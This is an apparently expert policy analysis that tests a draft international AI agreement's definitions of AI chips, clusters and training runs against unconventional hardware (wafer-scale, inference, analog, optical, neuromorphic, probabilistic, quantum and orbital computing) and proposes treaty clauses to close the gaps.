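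A gap in a treaty rarely benefits all parties equally. Russia had experience with missile trains, which the United States had never deployed, while the United States had armed drones years before Russia. In computing, American export controls give China an extra reason to develop processors that do not depend on the most advanced factories. If such a processor succeeded and fell outside the treaty's definition, the limits would constrain the United States much more than China, and China would have little reason to agree to an amendment. The gap could also favor the United States, whose companies and laboratories are investing heavily in unconventional hardware.

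Finally, a disputed gap damages trust even if nobody exploits it on a large scale. Russia's unusual weapons are few compared with its ordinary missiles, yet they gave opponents of New START an argument for letting the whole treaty lapse. In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010), General Kevin Chilton, who then commanded American nuclear forces, testified that without such a treaty's insight into Russian forces, the United States would have to guess, and might build too little for its security or spend money on weapons it did not need. Governments that suspected each other of having large amounts of uncounted computing power would face the same problem.

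### A clause for new kinds of hardware

New START's clause on new kinds of arms let a party raise a question but left the weapon unlimited until both sides agreed on an answer. An AI agreement could reverse this:

> A Party that believes a new kind of computing device could be practical for activities restricted by this Agreement may refer it to the Technical Body. Within 30 days of the referral, each Party shall declare all devices of that kind on its territory. From then on, the devices count towards the limit on clusters according to their measured performance. The Technical Body shall decide within 90 days of the referral whether the devices are AI chips. If it makes no decision, they continue to count.

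Under this rule, the country that built the device would no longer benefit from delay. The rule would also let inspectors find out how many devices there were while the argument continued, which the voluntary arrangement for neptunium cannot guarantee.

A government could abuse a referral clause by referring every promising product of a rival's industry, either to learn about it or to frighten its customers. To limit this, the parties could allow each government only a few referrals a year, require evidence that the device can do the relevant calculations, and keep the declarations confidential. The manufacturer could continue to sell the device while the referral was pending, although buyers with large clusters would have to accept inspection. The clause also works only for devices that another party knows about, so a state that developed a new processor in secret would be under no pressure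 until an intelligence agency, an inspector or a whistleblower found it.

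## Testing a draft against kinds of computing it does not name

A referral clause deals with gaps once the agreement is in force. Drafters can find many of these gaps before signature by checking the treaty's definitions against machines that already exist in data centres and laboratories.

### A procedure for reviewers

1. **List the candidates.** Include anything on which somebody has trained or run a neural network, even a prototype or a simulated device. Include mixed systems in which ordinary chips do part of the work.
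2. **Check the definitions of chip, cluster and training run separately.** Write down the words that include or exclude the device. "Covered" means that the words clearly include it, and "doubtful" means that a competent lawyer could argue either side.
3. **Calculate the measure.** Try to work out H100-equivalents, memory and FLOP from figures that an inspector could obtain. If that is impossible, the device is doubtful at best, even if the words fit.
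4. **Estimate the scale.** Work out how many devices would equal the cluster limit and whether anyone could buy that many.
5. **Find out who would have to act.** Name the body that could close the gap, the article that empowers it and whoever could block it.

Estimating the scale stops a reviewer from treating every laboratory curiosity as an emergency.

The MIRI draft would prohibit a dangerous project even if a gap in the definitions left out the machine it used. Article I prohibits the development of superintelligence "by any means", and the definition of AI includes any "computational system" that does certain tasks. But the owner of such a machine would not have to declare it, and inspectors would have no routine right to see it.

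### Digital chips with unusual designs

#### Wafer-scale processors

Chip makers normally print many processors on a silicon disc called a wafer and cut them apart. Cerebras keeps most of the wafer in one piece. Its current processor, the WSE-3, has 900,000 cores and 44 GB of memory. Each core has its own 48 KB of memory and exchanges messages only with its four neighbours (*Stencil Computations on Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine*, 2026). The technology is already commercial. In January 2026, OpenAI announced an agreement worth over $10 billion for 750 megawatts of Cerebras capacity through 2028, according to Patel and Singh's survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026).

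The WSE-3 is clearly an AI chip. *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems* (2025) lists 14- and 7-nanometre processes for the first two generations, both well within the draft's 28-nanometre limit, and the WSE-3, the third generation, uses a newer process still.

The cluster limit is harder to apply because Cerebras's published peak of 125 × 10^15 operations per second assumes sparsity, which the draft's formula excludes. If sparsity doubles the speed, one wafer equals 63 H100s and needs monitoring. If sparsity multiplies the speed by eight, one wafer equals 15.8 H100s and falls just under the limit of 16. Two wafers would exceed the limit in either case.

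It is unclear how the memory limit applies, because the draft does not specify whether external memory counts as "accelerator memory". The wafer's 44 GB is far below 1,280 GB, but the system can use up to 1.2 million GB of external memory. Inspectors could test a wafer to determine its speed, so the draft should let them test any chip whose maker publishes no usable speed figure.

#### Chips made only for running models

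Some companies build accelerators only for inference. The processor from the American company Groq holds all its data in 230 MB of very fast memory on the chip, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 576 chips. Qualcomm's AI200 instead has 768 GB of cheaper, slower memory on each card. Both designs are commercial, and Patel and Singh report that NVIDIA licensed Groq's technology in December 2025 for roughly $20 billion.

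Scher and colleagues name inference in their definition of an AI chip, so it covers these products. At 750 trillion 8-bit operations per second, a Groq chip has a TPP of 6,000. Forty-three of them exceed the cluster limit, and the 576 chips equal about 218 H100s. Their combined memory is 132 GB, so the cluster is covered only because of the speed limit.

Qualcomm has not disclosed the AI200's speed. But two cards hold 1,536 GB, so the memory limit that MIRI added in 2026 covers them if that limit counts this kind of memory. Under the earlier version from If Anyone Builds It, an inspector would have had to measure the speed.

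### Analog and optical hardware

#### Computing inside memory

Moving numbers between memory and processor takes far more energy than the arithmetic. Samsung and SK Hynix have therefore built memory chips with small processors inside. Patel and Singh consider this the most promising near-term answer to the memory bottleneck, though they see it as a complement to GPUs. Each SK Hynix chip performs about a trillion operations per second, so almost 16,000 of them would reach the cluster limit.

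Such a product may not be "designed primarily for AI computations", since it also works as ordinary memory. If inspectors didn't count it as an AI chip, they would miss the arithmetic done in the memory beside a GPU. The amount is small today but would grow if the designs succeeded.

Analog versions use the memory cells themselves to multiply. Each cell stores a model parameter as a conductance. A voltage across the cell produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, and the currents from a column of cells add up on a shared wire. The array therefore multiplies a whole table of numbers at once, without performing separate floating-point operations.

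The American company Mythic introduced a processor of this kind, the M1076, in 2021. It uses a 40-nanometre process, so the MIRI draft excludes it. The draft's speed formula also fits it badly, because the formula requires the bit length of the numbers multiplied, and an analog current has a noise level rather than a bit length. Mythic advertised up to 25 trillion operations per second. If these count as 8-bit operations, the chip has a TPP of 200, and 1,266 chips would reach the cluster limit. Counting them as 4-bit operations would double the number of chips needed to reach the limit, so the owner would naturally argue for 4 bits.

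#### Optical processors

An optical processor encodes numbers in light and sends it through a mesh of tiny devices that split and recombine the beams. The mesh's settings represent the model's parameters, and the light that comes out represents the result of multiplying the two. Patel and Singh place optical computing for frontier models "firmly in the research stage". Noise limits its precision, and converting signals between light and electricity uses most of the energy. No practical optical memory exists, so the parameters have to stay in electronic memory. Companies that set out to compute with light have found their most immediate market in optical links between ordinary chips.

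No floating-point operations take place in the mesh, but an inspector can work out an equivalent:

operations per second = 2 × rows × columns × inputs per second

A mesh with 64 rows and 64 columns that accepts a billion inputs a second performs the equivalent of 8.2 × 10^12 operations per second. By that count, about 1,900 of these meshes would match 16 H100s.

The 28-nanometre limit is the greater obstacle. Factories often make silicon optical circuits on processes of 45 to 90 nanometres, because the light has a wavelength of over 1,000 nanometres and finer features would help little. A fast optical processor could therefore fall outside the definition because of its feature size, regardless of its power. Some designs pass light through a stack of patterned layers instead of using a chip, and nobody would call that stack an integrated circuit.

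Inspectors might still be able to inspect an optical processor if the electronic chip that controls it meets the definition, but they would then be measuring the speed of the controller rather than the processor. Optical links cause less trouble, because any useful one exceeds the draft's limit of 25 Gbit/s between machines.

### Spiking, probabilistic and quantum machines

#### Neuromorphic chips

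Neuromorphic chips imitate nerve cells. Their artificial neurons send a brief pulse, or spike, only after receiving enough input, so the chip uses energy mainly when neurons fire. The largest systems include Intel's Hala Point, installed at Sandia National Laboratories in 2024, which has 1.15 billion neurons on 1,152 chips, and China's Darwin Monkey, which has over two billion neurons. Patel and Singh judge that no neuromorphic chip can run a frontier-scale model. They estimate that the largest spiking language models, which are built for these chips, are a hundredth to a thousandth of the size of the language models in use.

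These chips are designed for AI, so most are covered if they meet the 28-nanometre limit. BrainChip's Akida, a commercial design for small devices, meets it exactly. Measuring these chips is more difficult, because a spike triggers additions rather than floating-point multiplications, and the number of additions depends on how active the network is. Intel claimed up to 20 × 10^15 operations per second for Hala Point when it runs conventional networks. That equals about 20 H100s by number of operations, which is over the cluster limit. If they are 8-bit operations, the TPP formula gives the equivalent of 10 H100s, which is under the limit. The two measures also conflict for NVIDIA's B300.

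#### Probabilistic and thermodynamic hardware

Probabilistic and thermodynamic computers use the random noise that ordinary computers are designed to suppress. The programmer describes a problem as an energy function in which good answers have low energy, and the machine's random fluctuations tend to settle into those low-energy states. The machine's basic step is to redraw the value of one unit at random, with odds that depend on the unit's neighbours.

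Most of this work still runs on ordinary hardware. The demonstrations in *Thermalizing Stochastic Programs* (2026) all run in software. In *First hardware demonstration of a continuous-state probabilistic computer with programmable energy-defined sampling*, Chao, Tu and colleagues (2026) built a prototype from a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a general-purpose chip whose circuits its owner can reconfigure. The prototype factors 4,891 and restores damaged images of handwritten digits. It generates its random numbers digitally, and the team leaves a physical source of randomness for later.

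Under the MIRI draft, an FPGA counts as an AI chip only if somebody applies the sentence saying that hardware "may" be included because it can be repurposed. This gap is small, since FPGAs have slow memory connections and Patel and Singh find that they cannot approach an H100 in training. It is also doubtful whether a purpose-built probabilistic chip would count, because its maker could say it was designed to solve scheduling problems.

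#### Quantum computers

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1, and manipulates them with operations called gates. Quantum annealers instead search for low-energy states. Google's 2024 Willow chip has 105 qubits. IBM announced plans in 2025 for a 2029 machine with 200 error-corrected qubits that could run 100 million gates in one computation. Training Llama 3.1 405B on a single token takes about 2.4 × 10^12 floating-point operations, which is about 24,000 times the number of gates in that computation.

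That comparison is only a rough guide, because a quantum gate has no fixed equivalent in floating-point operations. A quantum computer may need only a few gates for a task that would take an ordinary computer billions of operations, and may have no advantage on another task. The MIRI draft doesn't cover the hardware either. Some quantum computers hold single atoms in a vacuum, and the chips in others have no process node comparable to those of ordinary processors.

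### Where the draft's terms stop fitting

An inspector can work out how many mathematical operations an analog or optical array performs from its size, but for a probabilistic computer the number depends on how the programmer sets up the problem. Chao and colleagues needed two units for a factoring task that took 133 in a standard binary formulation, and a developer could report either number. They also caution that equal counts of unit updates do not imply equal amounts of arithmetic.

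"Parameters" has a similar weakness, because the draft explains the word as specifications of how information moves "through a neural network". *Generative thermodynamic computing* (2025) describes a simulated machine that turns noise into images. In a physical version, the machine's energy landscape would hold the necessary information, with no digital neural network. A developer could argue that such a machine has no parameters and therefore no training run. Replacing the explanation with "any adjustable quantity, digital or physical, that determines an AI's output" would prevent that argument.

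The words "gradient-based or other search/learning methods" are more robust. *Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent* (2025) reports training a simulated machine by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts parameters in the direction that reduces error. An earlier study used a genetic algorithm, which varies the most successful versions of a design. The wording covers both methods. But Chao and colleagues stored 200 images without training, by writing them directly into the energy function. Nobody can build a frontier model that way today, but a machine programmed directly with its abilities would fall outside every training limit in the draft.

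Systems that combine different kinds of computing are a more practical problem. In *From Independent to Correlated Diffusion* (2026), a probabilistic computer draws random samples and passes them to a neural network on a GPU, which sends back probabilities for the next round. An inspector who counted only the GPU's operations would miss the probabilistic computer's sampling.

### Results for the MIRI draft

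| Kind of hardware | AI chip | Cluster limit | Training run | When the gap matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer-scale processors | Covered | Doubtful for one wafer | Covered | Now |
| Inference chips | Covered | Doubtful if the maker discloses no speed | Covered | Now |
| FPGAs | Doubtful | Doubtful | Covered | Now, but minor |
| Processors inside memory | Doubtful | Doubtful | Covered | Within a few years |
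| Analog chips above 28 nanometres | Not covered | Not covered | Doubtful | If makers scale them up |
| Optical chips above 28 nanometres | Not covered | Not covered | Doubtful | If makers scale them up |
| Neuromorphic chips at 28 nanometres or below | Covered | Doubtful | Doubtful | Perhaps never |
| Purpose-built probabilistic chips | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful | Unknown |
| Quantum computers | Not covered | Not covered | Doubtful | Perhaps never |

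The gaps that matter now concern wafer-scale processors and inference chips, which customers can already buy in large numbers. The uncertainty about them comes from missing figures that a laboratory could measure in days. An agreement signed next year would benefit more from a settled way to test these chips than from a perfect definition of a quantum computer. The parties should still delete the 28-nanometre limit, because it excludes real devices and adds little.

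Quantum and neuromorphic machines may never matter for training large models. Quantum computers would have to load enormous amounts of data and perform far more steps than any machine planned for this decade could. Developers of neuromorphic machines have not yet trained large spiking models successfully. One common method is to convert a model already trained on ordinary hardware, and the draft's limits would apply to that training.

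Probabilistic hardware is the hardest kind to classify because there is little evidence for the very large savings claimed for it. *Thermalizing Stochastic Programs* cites simulations in which such devices need between a ten-thousandth and a millionth of a GPU's energy for some tasks. *Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent* estimates an advantage of more than seven orders of magnitude. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts. An equivalent machine that used a ten-thousandth of that power would draw about one watt, and inspectors could no longer find hidden sites by their electricity use or heat. Simulated savings on small tasks are weak evidence for savings on frontier models, but a mistake here would be serious enough to justify an annual check.

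#### Who would have to act

Most of these repairs require changing the technical definitions, and either the United States or China may veto such a change. The Director-General can use her emergency power to change the boundaries of restricted research, but not the definition of an AI chip. She could therefore prohibit research on optical processors immediately, but could not count those already in use as AI chips.

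The draft's article on research restricts the design of better "AI chips", which leaves out devices that are not AI chips. It also restricts advances in making "AI-relevant chips", a wider term that the draft never defines. The earlier *Article VIII* on the If Anyone Builds It website restricted all research into AI paradigms beyond machine learning. Scher and colleagues narrowed this to research that would materially advance towards superintelligence or undermine verification.

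The draft already contains a broader term, "AI hardware", which means all computer hardware for training and running AIs, with no process limit and no requirement that the device be an integrated circuit. If the cluster limit applied to the processors within that term, it would cover optical and quantum machines, though a measure of their performance would still be needed.

### Data centres in orbit

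The definitions of chip, cluster and training run all cover computing in orbit, because an H100 is the same chip there as on the ground. The difficulty is deciding who has authority over a chip in orbit and how an inspector would reach it. Orbital computing is at an early stage. The American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite with one H100 in November 2025, and Google announced plans that month to launch two prototype satellites with its own AI chips by early 2027.

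Seventeen satellites with one H100 each, joined by laser links faster than 25 Gbit/s, would exceed the MIRI draft's cluster limit. The Outer Space Treaty leaves jurisdiction over a satellite with the state that registers it, so that state would have to declare the cluster. The inspection rules assume a site on the ground:

- Declared facilities must be open to physical inspection. The draft's example is a site that inspectors can reach within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights.
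- In a challenge inspection, "the nation in which the site is present" must grant access within 24 hours. A satellite is in no nation.
- A state that leaves the agreement must remove clusters "from its territory" or disable them. It could argue that this does not apply to clusters in orbit.

The draft does give inspectors an opportunity before launch. Parties must announce any transfer of AI chips 14 days ahead, and the Technical Body must approve it. An added clause could use that moment:

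> No Party shall launch AI chips, or allow their launch from its territory, unless the Technical Body has inspected them and can monitor and disable them in orbit, and the state of registry has accepted all duties that would apply if the chips were on its territory.

This would be expensive for satellite operators, and a hostile intelligence agency might also be able to use the Technical Body's remote switch. A company could register its satellites in a state outside the agreement, but it would still have to launch them. Few countries can launch heavy satellites, so the clause could work if those countries joined. Small satellites that process their own photographs would need an exemption, perhaps for anything below one H100-equivalent that cannot join a larger network.

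### Five repairs and their costs

#### Equivalence based on work done

> If a device's operations cannot be counted under Annex A, its performance is the number of 16-bit operations per second that the best known method on an H100 would need to match the device's results on the tests in Annex B.

This would give optical, probabilistic and quantum machines a place on the same scale as GPUs. The main drawback is that the comparison is uncertain. Chao and colleagues report that their prototype solved one factoring task about 33,000 times as fast as one kind of conventional software. But when both ran on an ordinary processor, a specialised method was faster than their own approach. The words "best known method" are therefore essential, although the best method may change every year.

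The tests would also have to resemble AI work, or a machine that was fast only at factoring would count as a supercomputer. Makers usually tune products to do well on tests, but here they would have a reason to make them do badly, so the testers would need full access to the device and its software.

#### Presumption of coverage

> Until the Technical Body finds otherwise, a device counts as an AI chip with the highest performance its maker has claimed if (a) nobody can calculate its performance under Annex A or B and (b) anyone has run a model with more than a billion parameters on it.

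This extends the presumption in the combined definition of an AI chip to devices that nobody can yet measure. A threshold of a billion parameters exempts most university prototypes, including the spiking language models that Patel and Singh describe, the larger of which has 216 million parameters. But it would soon affect companies, since BrainChip hopes to run a model with 1.2 billion parameters on a small device.

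Start-ups that exaggerate to investors would have those claims used against them. Some would then publish less, making the Technical Body's work harder. A government could also prolong the uncertainty about a foreign competitor by asking for more tests, so the Technical Body should have a deadline.

#### Notice before deployment

> Each Party shall notify the Technical Body 90 days before anyone in its jurisdiction first sells or installs a device that trains or runs AI models by a physical principle or number format not listed in Annex A.

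The Technical Body would learn of a new kind of machine while few existed. The phrase about physical principles and number formats is meant to spare makers from reporting each year's new model, but it would still cover many harmless experiments unless the parties added a minimum performance level.

Confidentiality is the harder problem. Under the MIRI draft, the Technical Body must pass everything it receives to the United States and China. A Korean or German company would therefore give details of an unreleased product to the governments of its largest competitors. The notice should include the product's performance and numbers but not its design. Requiring notice would not address a secret military project.

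#### No circumvention

> No Party shall use computing devices outside these definitions to do what this Agreement prohibits with AI chips, or help anyone else to do so.

The MIRI draft already prohibits rotating chips among sites to defeat monitoring. That prohibition applies only to AI chips, so a laboratory could buy uncounted optical processors for the same purpose without violating it. The proposed sentence would prohibit such purchases, and it would put little burden on honest laboratories because it creates no paperwork.

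A clause against circumvention is a weak tool for inspectors, who would first have to find the device and then show what it was doing. It also invites accusations. The unratified SALT II arms treaty of 1979 forbade circumvention "in any other manner", and American allies worried that Moscow would invoke the clause against transfers of weapons technology to them. Washington had to assure them that it added no new duties. An AI agreement should likewise state that researching, selling or owning devices it does not cover is not in itself circumvention.

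#### Scheduled technical review

> Every 12 months the Technical Body shall apply the review procedure in Annex C to every kind of computing device it knows of and propose a change for each gap it finds.

The MIRI draft provides for a review conference every three years, but some chips have a commercial life shorter than that. An annual review by specialists would be cheaper than a conference and could feed its findings into the procedure for changing annexes.

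The people who understand a new device best usually work for the company that makes it, so the Technical Body would need rules on conflicts of interest and enough money to hire its own experts. Evaders could use a public list of uncovered devices to decide what to buy, but if the Technical Body kept the list secret, smaller parties would have to accept new restrictions without seeing the reasons for them. It could publish each finding once the corresponding change had taken effect, but a veto would then keep the most serious gaps secret, because the changes to close them would never take effect.
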